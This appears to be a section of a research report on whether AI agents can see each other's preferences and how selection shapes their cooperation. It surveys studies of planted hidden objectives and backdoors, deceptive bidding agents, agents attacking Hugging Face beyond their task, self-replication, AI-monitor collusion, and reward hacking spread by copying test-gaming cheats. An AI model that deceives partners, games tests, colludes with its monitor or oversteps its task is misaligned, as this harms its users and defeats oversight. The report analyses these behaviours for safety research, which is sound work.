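| Behaviour | What the agent did in the situations observed | What it would do in other situations | Its partners and anyone who can test it |

### Stated objectives and identity cards

Several developers publish rules for their models. As Ao and Wu note, OpenAI's Model Spec contains some rules that customers and users cannot override, but leaves other behaviour open to adjustment. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is similar. A partner who read these documents would learn the limits on an agent's behaviour but not what its operator had asked for, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can run on the same model, under the same rules, with opposite objectives.

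Partners would also need to know whether the agent follows its published rules, but a thorough check might expose a firm's internal information and trade secrets, as Chassang notes.

Agents from different firms also need a way to identify themselves. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard for communication between agents, provides an "Agent Card", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes as a "self-describing manifest". Its fields include the agent's name, provider, version, skills and security requirements. Ao and Wu point out that the card does not yet certify any limits on behaviour. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the standard is for "potentially opaque" systems that work together without access to each other's internals.

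Since version 0.3 of the protocol, a card can include a digital signature. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends signatures because someone could forge a trusted agent's card and divert work meant for that agent. A valid signature shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it. This makes it harder for an agent to pose as another with a good record, but an agent with a genuine, signed card can still defect.

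### Programs that read each other

One program can read another's source code, a kind of visibility that people never have. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz used this to define a "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. The players are in equilibrium if neither can gain by submitting a different program.

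*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates the idea with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the running example, two CliqueBots earn 3 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the programs meet only once, and it does not depend on what either player prefers.

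Tennenholtz proved that when players act through programs that can read one another's code, any outcome they could reach by choosing independently can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least their minmax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, readable code therefore makes mutual cooperation possible but does not rule out mutual defection.

CliqueBot is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two defect. Later designs avoid this by responding to what the other program will do instead of how its code is written.

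One design, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two programs of this design cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so the proof exists and they find it. These programs never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

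*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. The ε chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability r against Oesterheld's program. With the running example's payoffs, the opponent earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)r. If ε is below two thirds, it does best by always cooperating, which earns it 3. With ε at 0.1, always defecting would earn it only 1.3. However, the program requires a lot of computation. At the same ε, it needs an average of nine nested simulations for each decision when it meets a copy of itself.

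Cooper and colleagues extended the method to games with more than two players. They also proved that simulation cannot support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

### What language models do with readable code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. The models had to predict whether each of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84.2 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string.

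Newer models would probably do better. But the task is easier than recognising an agent's type, because unconditional cooperators and reciprocators both count as cooperative. A partner would need to tell them apart to decide whether it could get away with defecting.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The programs then played a ten-move Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Some agents were instructed only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

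The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they often used code designed to mislead, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. When the researchers applied the replicator dynamic to the average payoffs, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents.

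Reading code may have contributed little to this cooperation. The programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so strategies like tit-for-tat could succeed without reading code, and programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 study by Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not settle on cooperation.

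### When the program calls a neural network

In that experiment, the language model was not used again during the match once an agent had written its program, so an opponent could read everything that would determine the next ten moves. Most AI agents instead run code that assembles a prompt, sends it to a language model and carries out the action the model outputs.

A partner that read all the code around an agent's model would learn what information goes into the model and what the agent can do with the answer, but not whether the answer will be to cooperate. That depends on billions of weights, which are often on the provider's servers. Even a partner that had the weights could not work out what a large model will do just by reading them, because nobody can yet do this. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about such a network's output. A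 program that cooperates only when it has a proof would therefore defect against most AI agents.

Simulation could still work if the partner could run the same model with the same private instructions and conversation. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a simulation may not match the real decision. If a model defects in one match in a hundred, a partner simulating even a perfect copy can learn only that the risk of defection is 1 per cent. The strict cooperators in Heller and Mohlin's theorem would defect because of that risk.

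### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied programs that have partial information about each other. The payoffs are the ones used throughout this report, with 1 subtracted from each. There are eight programs, and each receives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. The transparency level, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Programs also have a level of caution, which is how high the probability of a suitable partner must be before they cooperate.

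Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when t was 0.47. When t was 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 if the information came from similarities in the programs' behaviour and 0.07 if it came from similarities in their code. At a caution level of 1, cooperation required complete transparency. (The results depend partly on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.)

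These results are more encouraging than the finding that any p below 1 leaves no stable state. In both models, the most cautious cooperators need perfect visibility. The models differ on tolerant cooperators, probably because Duclaux and colleagues allow only eight programs, whereas Heller and Mohlin allow newcomers with any preferences, including those that defect just rarely enough for tolerant cooperators to accept it. Partial transparency may be enough for AI agents if few kinds of rival can arise, but the threshold of 0.48 does not estimate the p they would need, because t and p measure different things.

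Duclaux and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on their choice of programs. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. Then, if players do not randomise between programs, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

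This limit applies no matter how much else the opponent can see. An opponent might know an AI agent's developer, version and published constitution, but in a single match this knowledge would not support cooperation if another agent that shares all three could defect.

### Looking for hidden objectives

Researchers who cannot read a model's objectives directly can look for signs of them. They usually test their methods on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour, so that they know what the methods should find.

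In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped less. The average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent, depending on how the researchers had trained the target.

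These success rates give a sense of scale for p, though they do not measure it. Cooperators that care who their partner is are stable only if p is above one third, because a defector earns 4 − 3p against them, while they earn 3. At p = 0.58 a defector would earn 2.26, but at p = 0.22 it would earn 3.34 and spread. Cooperators that care only about actions would not be stable at either value.

A stronger investigator might succeed more often. But an objective that developed gradually in ordinary training might be harder to find than a planted one, and few agents could question a partner this thoroughly before a deal.

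*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could find a hidden rule without running the model that contained it. Bulut trained versions of a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to send web requests to the wrong address whenever a secret phrase appeared. A script summarised on one page how each version's weights differed from the original's. From these summaries, the language model flagged 40 of 47 versions with the hidden rule and 7 of 320 clean ones.

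Suppose that 100 of 10,000 agents had such a rule and the test worked equally well on them. It would flag about 85 of those 100, along with about 217 agents without the rule. About 15 of the roughly 9,700 agents that passed would still have the rule. Tolerant cooperators could accept that risk, but strict cooperators would defect against every agent that passed.

The test also missed all 48 models in which the rule was in a small add-on to the original weights. The same language model did better when it could compare the outputs of the original and altered models on a few tasks, finding 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48.

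*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) also found that outputs were more informative than internal signals. The researchers tampered with one task in each of 108 models, and an auditor had to identify it from 141 candidates. When the auditor compared each model's outputs with the original model's, the right task ranked in the top three for 73 models. Two internal signals achieved this for only 25 and 29 models. The auditor could identify the right task every time from internal signals only when it also had clean models with similar training, which a trading partner would rarely have.

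Activations can still reveal something about objectives. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert. They found features associated with each objective, and suppressing those features stopped the behaviour. But they located the features using text in which the models were already pursuing the objectives. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little extra training can expose a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings so far.

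Most of these methods require a model's weights, its activations or a copy of the original model. Developers have these, but their agents' trading partners usually do not. A developer could audit its own agents and publish the results, but the partners would then have to trust a firm that benefits when its agents appear honest. An independent auditor would not have that conflict of interest but would still miss some hidden objectives.

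### Behaviour and style

Agents that cannot inspect a partner's internal workings can still observe its behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can deter defection only if an agent cannot distinguish them from real interactions. Otherwise it can behave well in the tests and defect elsewhere. They relate this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated. Even an agent that does not recognise the tests might be honest in a hundred small test purchases but act differently when more is at stake.

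An agent may also be able to tell which model it is dealing with. Ao and Wu cite studies by McGovern and colleagues (2025) and Lu and colleagues (2026) that found lasting differences in style between models, though identification from style is imperfect. Recognising the model can be useful because models differ in how readily they cooperate; in the restaurant game described earlier, Llama-4-Maverick did so far more readily than GPT-5.2. But an exploitative agent could use the same knowledge to choose its targets.

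Recognising a model does not reveal its instructions or any later training. All 56 models in *AuditBench* are versions of the same Llama model, so an agent that recognised the Llama model would still not know which of the 14 behaviours its partner had.

Agents may sometimes be able to cooperate without reading each other's objectives, if they have a measure of how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies when programs should cooperate if this measure is the only information they are given about an opponent. AI agents might use a shared model as a sign of similarity. But two agents with the same model and different operators could write in the same style and still make opposite choices, so the measure would have to reflect how they act in the game itself.

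### Whether there is a stable preference to see

This assumes that an AI agent has stable preferences. In Heller and Mohlin's model, an agent keeps the same utility function from one match to the next. If an AI agent's aims depend on how someone words a request, or change during a task, a partner could inspect it perfectly and still be wrong about what it will do later.

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. Yuan and colleagues found models switching from deceptive to honest answers, which suggests that models' preferences are not fully stable, but also that honest preferences may be more stable than deceptive ones. The drift in Chassang's farming simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulation had agents revise their constitutions and sometimes overwrote a principle at random.

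Chassang also describes a real case from 2026, in which AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared their methods on a message board, and their stated aims began to diverge. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its intended task but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another called the attack unethical and refused to take part. A partner could not have relied on these agents' original instructions to predict what each would do.

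### Observability as a design choice

Developers can make AI agents much easier to inspect than people are, so Chassang is right that observability is partly a design choice. A partner could learn more from published rules, signed identities and independent audits. But no available method makes the preferences of a large neural network fully visible. Without full visibility, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state among agents that care only about actions. Better inspection would therefore be more useful to agents that also care who their partner is, since they can tolerate a p well below 1.

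Developers might do better to take the final decision away from the neural network. Two operators could let language models negotiate a deal but leave each side's payment to a short program that both sides can read. Each program would pay only after checking that the other would pay too. The language models' preferences would then not affect the payment.

This is an inference from the work on program equilibrium, and it has limits. The operators would need proof that the program they had read was the one running. Otherwise, either side could substitute a program that looked the same but kept the money, and cooperation would fail for the reason that Duclaux and colleagues give. A short program can also check whether a payment has arrived much more easily than it can check whether advice was honest.

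Greater transparency between agents can be undesirable. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. The transparency that helps two trading agents keep a bargain could also help an AI system collude with its AI monitor against the people relying on them. A developer might therefore want to let trading agents read each other's code but limit what a monitor and the system it watches can learn about each other.

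## Whether selection among AI agents resembles the model

Even if AI agents could see one another's preferences perfectly, the cost condition would matter only if selection acted on them roughly as it does in Heller and Mohlin's model. The model assumes that types spread in proportion to what they earn, that newcomers are rare, that agents pair at random within a very large population, and that behaviour settles before the mix of types changes. AI populations meet some of these assumptions better than others.

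### What spreads when an agent succeeds

An AI agent's type has to include its weights, its instructions, and any lasting memory that affects what it pursues. Two agents with the same weights but opposite instructions have different subjective preferences. A developer can copy all of this exactly, which makes inheritance more reliable than in biology, but the reasons for copying vary much more.

| Process | What it passes on | What makes it spread |
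|---|---|---|
| Users and firms choose an agent | The whole agent | What it achieves for its owner, its price and its convenience |
| A developer trains a new version | Behaviour that earned reward in training | The developer's choice of rewards and tests |
| Operators copy one another's instructions or tools | Part of a type | Visible success |
| Agents imitate other agents | A behaviour, often only for one task | Exposure and signs of approval |
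| A developer updates all its agents | A new type | The developer's decision, whatever the old type earned |

The choice users and firms make among agents comes closest to the model. A firm that uses a purchasing agent sees what the agent saves it but rarely what the sellers lose. If one agent cooperates with sellers and earns 3 a deal, and another deceives them half the time and earns 3.5, the firm will prefer the second, and the sellers have no say in which agent it keeps.

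Firms also choose agents for reasons unrelated to these deals, which weakens selection for deception. If the deals account for a tenth of a firm's decision to keep an agent, the deceiver's lead of 0.5 counts for only 0.05, and slightly slower or more expensive service could cancel it.

### Breeding or natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish and deceptive AI systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how much they reproduce, and offspring inherit them. AI systems in a competitive market meet all three. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and Hendrycks thought the circumstances in which altruism evolves, such as kinship and reciprocity, would probably be missing between people and much more capable AI systems.

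Another reason to expect deception to spread is that an agent willing to break promises has more options than one that always keeps them. The reciprocators described earlier are an exception, as long as others can see their preferences.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) answer that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, but breeders made many dogs docile by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and Boudry and Friederich expect them to try to remove selfish or deceitful ones. They concede that some breeders want aggression, as with fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

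An AI system that understood how developers were selecting it could hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain its selfishness. For selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers stopping it.

This reply does not cover deception between agents with different owners. A purchasing agent could deceive a seller's agent without having selfish aims, because serving its owner may be reason enough. The owner profits from the deception, so people could keep full control over which agents get copied and still select for agents that deceive other people's agents. The theorem applies to this kind of deliberate breeding as well as to natural selection, provided that the types that earn more become more common.

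Developers can, however, reduce the advantage of deception by withdrawing deceivers. Suppose each type's share grows in proportion to its payoff, and deceivers earn 4 while cooperators earn 3. If developers withdraw a quarter of the deceivers in each generation, deceivers stop gaining share, since three quarters of 4 is 3. If developers also withdraw a tenth of the cooperators by mistake, they have to withdraw about a third of the deceivers.

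Such screening leaves behind the deceivers that are hardest to catch. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* includes a passage in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue, by analogy to antibiotics, that unless control is completely effective, it selects for the ability to evade it. They also object that no single breeder is in charge when anyone can copy and modify a published model. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central control, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce selfishness everywhere. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception currently lowers a model's fitness.

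Retraining can only reduce deception that a developer notices and wants to remove. A developer is likely to hear about it if its model deceives customers, but less likely to if the model misleads another company's agent in a private negotiation. The main concern in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is that developers have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

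Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do so. They say this is not yet a result of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software is more likely than a catastrophe. If agents did spread by copying themselves, their fitness would be their success at doing so. Payoffs from deals would affect an agent's fitness only if they helped it obtain computing power or avoid removal.

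### A few developers, many copies

Newcomers in the model are rare, but a developer supplying a quarter of all agents could update them all at once. In the earlier example, deceivers did better once they exceeded 10 per cent of the population, so one such update could break up cooperation even though the cost condition held.

A large developer's agents also meet one another often. Suppose they make up a share s of the population and all start defecting, while everyone else is deceived into cooperating with them. The defectors then earn 4 − 3s on average, so the switch benefits their owners only if s is below one third. But the other agents' average falls to 3 − 3s, so the defectors always earn 1 more than they do. A developer that cares about its customers' earnings might reject the switch, while one that wants its agents to outperform its rivals' might accept it. The second developer's decision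 is closer to selection in the model, which depends on relative earnings.

The developer could do better if its agents recognised one another, cooperated among themselves and exploited everyone else. They would then earn 4 − s, which is more than 3 unless they make up the whole population. Large developers therefore have a reason to build agents that treat one another differently from other agents.

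Boudry and Friederich also note that technology often changes in large, planned steps, and that developers borrow ideas from one another. Large steps are consistent with the theorem, which allows newcomers with any preferences. Borrowing helps deception spread, because once one operator finds a deception that works, others can copy that operator's instructions with almost no effort.

### When copies meet copies

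Copies of an AI agent might meet more often than they would under random pairing, for example when a firm uses the same agent on both sides of its internal transactions. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) shows how such matching can support cooperation even when agents cannot see each other's preferences.

The index of assortativity, σ, is the probability that an agent of the common type meets its own type minus the probability that an agent of a rare type meets the common type, taken as the rare type's share approaches zero. Agents of the common type then meet almost only each other, so σ is in effect the probability that a rare agent meets another of its own type. Under uniform random pairing, σ is zero.

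Let π be the fitness payoff, x an agent's own strategy and y its partner's. An agent with degree of morality κ maximises

(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first term is the agent's own payoff, and the second is what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. Alger and Weibull prove that preferences with κ = σ are stable against newcomers that would behave differently, if agents with these preferences have only one best reply to their own equilibrium behaviour. With random pairing, κ is zero and the agents are selfish.

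In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from defection to cooperation lowers π(x, y) by 1 and raises π(x, x) by 2, so an agent cooperates if κ is above one third. A rare defector meets another defector with probability σ, so it earns 4 − 3σ on average. This is less than the cooperators' 3 if σ is above one third, and cooperation is then stable even though agents cannot see each other's preferences.

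Matching among copies gives less protection against deceivers that cooperate with one another. If they deceive cooperators with probability q at a cost of k, they earn 3 + (1 − σ)qg − k when rare. To keep them out, (1 − σ)g must be no larger than c. If a rare deceiver met its own kind half the time, half the usual cost of deception would be enough. (This combines two separate models and covers only one kind of newcomer.)

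A developer can supply many of the agents in a population without raising σ. If it supplies 60 per cent of them and pairing is random, cooperators and defectors both meet its agents 60 per cent of the time, so σ is still zero. But if one firm used a new variant mainly for internal transactions, so that the variant dealt with copies of itself 60 per cent of the time, defection would earn it only 2.2.

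### Machines that build machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study a different kind of selection, in which AI spreads by influencing what an economy produces. Firms use machines and electricity to produce either consumer goods or more machines. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm decides how much electricity its machine gets, but the AI in the machine decides how to divide the output between consumer goods and new machines. An AI with parameter h first produces up to h new machines, each with a copy of its own software, and turns any remaining output into consumer goods.

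Production uses up the machines, so each must build one replacement to keep their number constant. The efficient AI therefore has h = 1. If each machine has enough electricity to produce 1.5 units of output, an efficient one produces one replacement and 0.5 units of consumer goods. If a copying error creates a machine with h = 1.1, that machine produces 1.1 copies of itself and only 0.4 units of consumer goods. With the same supply of electricity, its descendants increase by 10 per cent each generation.

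Prices can prevent this if buyers know exactly which AI each machine contains. Machines that build too many copies can then be worthless, so a firm that owns one cannot cover its electricity costs by producing more of them. The firm therefore gives the machine too little electricity to build more than one copy. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy can be stable with suitable prices. But if buyers cannot distinguish between machines, all machines get the same electricity, and any with h above 1 can spread. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce just more machines, which leaves people with nothing to consume.

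The outcome is equally bad if transparency is almost perfect. Suppose buyers see how many machines a seller's machine built, with a random error of at most a. Efficient machines then produce readings between 1 − a and 1 + a, so a machine with h slightly above 1 stands out only when the error is near its maximum. Ely and Szentes calculate what happens even if the market destroys all the offspring of any machine with an abnormally high reading. The average number of surviving offspring is at least

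h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(z) is the probability that the error is no greater than z. This equals 1 when h is 1. A small increase in h produces proportionally more offspring, but at first the risk of detection rises much more slowly, because the model makes errors close to the maximum very rare. Some machine with h just above 1 can therefore always spread, and every efficient equilibrium is unstable. The only stable outcome is again zero consumption.

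For example, suppose errors can be as large as 0.1, with larger errors steadily rarer. The market catches a machine with h = 1.01 only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the machine leaves about 1.005 surviving copies. It catches one with h = 1.02 about 2 per cent of the time, just enough to stop it spreading. If the maximum error falls to 0.05, the most successful variant leaves only about 1.001 copies and takes roughly 1,850 generations to increase tenfold, compared with 470 before. Better monitoring can therefore delay the problem for a very long time, but it does not make the efficient economy stable.

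The result also depends on how errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the market would catch the machine with h = 1.01 about 5 per cent of the time. The machine would then leave only 0.96 surviving copies on average, so destroying the offspring of suspicious machines would stop it from spreading.

In Ely and Szentes's model, as in Heller and Mohlin's when visibility is imperfect, newcomers can benefit by departing only slightly from what the population tolerates. But Ely and Szentes's machines do not play against one another or bear a cost for being able to deceive, so the result does not test the cost condition. It also assumes that AI copies its own software into every new machine and that people cannot change that software. Developers can retrain today's systems, so the result is more relevant to a future in which developers can no longer do so.

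### When agents rewrite their own instructions

The assumption that behaviour settles before types change is plausible when a new type requires a new model, since developers usually take much longer to release a model than agents take to adjust to each other. In the restaurant game, for example, some agents changed their announcements within four rounds. But an agent that revises its own instructions after every deal, much as Chassang's farming agents revised their constitutions, may change type as quickly as it learns how others behave.

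Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested agents that could rewrite their instructions after bidding for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents privately knew their own costs and abilities, and a client chose between them using only what they said. An auditor that could see this private information counted their false claims. GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor.

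Before revising their instructions, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-turn bids, even though the instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised this range to 90–98 per cent. Agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their instructions once. The table shows the results without explicit permission.

| Model | Contracts won before | Contracts won after | Turns with deception before | Turns with deception after |
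|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

The gains are hard to interpret because the initial win rates are low. The client was instructed to choose one of the two bidders, yet neither won more than 12 per cent of single-turn contests. In longer exchanges, their win rates added up to 100 per cent, as they should. The deception figures are also inconsistent. In a single-turn bid, the share of turns with deception should equal the share of bids with a false claim, but Ying and colleagues report 52 and 88 per cent for Qwen.

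The rules also made lying attractive. In one scenario, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements. The winner never has to deliver the website, so it can't be punished for a false promise.

In a smaller test, agents told to compete honestly also did well, and Gemini won every contract. But these agents still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four when agents revised their instructions without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as extra rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims. The test therefore does not show whether honest bidders could have done well.

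Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they did not test its stability. One bidder revised its instructions once, and no type of bidder became more or less common. To test stability, researchers would need to add a few honest bidders to a market full of deceptive ones and see whether the honest bidders won more contracts. Clients in that market should also be able to learn which bidders keep their promises. Ying and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence about where deceptive newcomers could come from, since one round of reflection made agents deceive more often.

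### Cheating by example

Agents can also change their behaviour by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to cheat to pass the test and to report a problem they could not solve. Some agents could see their teammates' earlier code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

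When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents copied cheats less often when the record showed that the check had rejected them, but most still copied them. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat.

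This copying does not closely match selection in the model, where types spread because they earn more. Cheating spread more when it was approved, but even unsuccessful cheats spread. Vaid suggests that agents treated an accepted cheat as permission and also learned from the record how to cheat. Learning from the record could spread a behaviour even when it brings no benefit.

Vaid also placed a single cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent in the first round after exposure to 30 per cent three rounds later. Warnings kept it to 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Vaid's agents did not trade, and their cheating did not reduce anyone else's payoff. If agents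 also traded mainly with their neighbours, the clustering of cheats would make defectors meet one another more often, which could help cooperators.

The agents' models and basic instructions stayed the same in each experiment, so the results show imitation within a run rather than selection between types. The behaviour seems unlikely to last long enough for selection to act on it. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Training a new model on accepted work that included cheats could make the behaviour last longer, but Vaid did not test this.

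The models also differed in ways that selection could act on. In a later test, gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 96 per cent of the time after seeing one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A firm that kept only agents whose code passed the visible tests would favour gpt-5.6-luna. If the firm also ran hidden tests before accepting any work, as Vaid recommends, cheating would be much less likely to help an agent survive.
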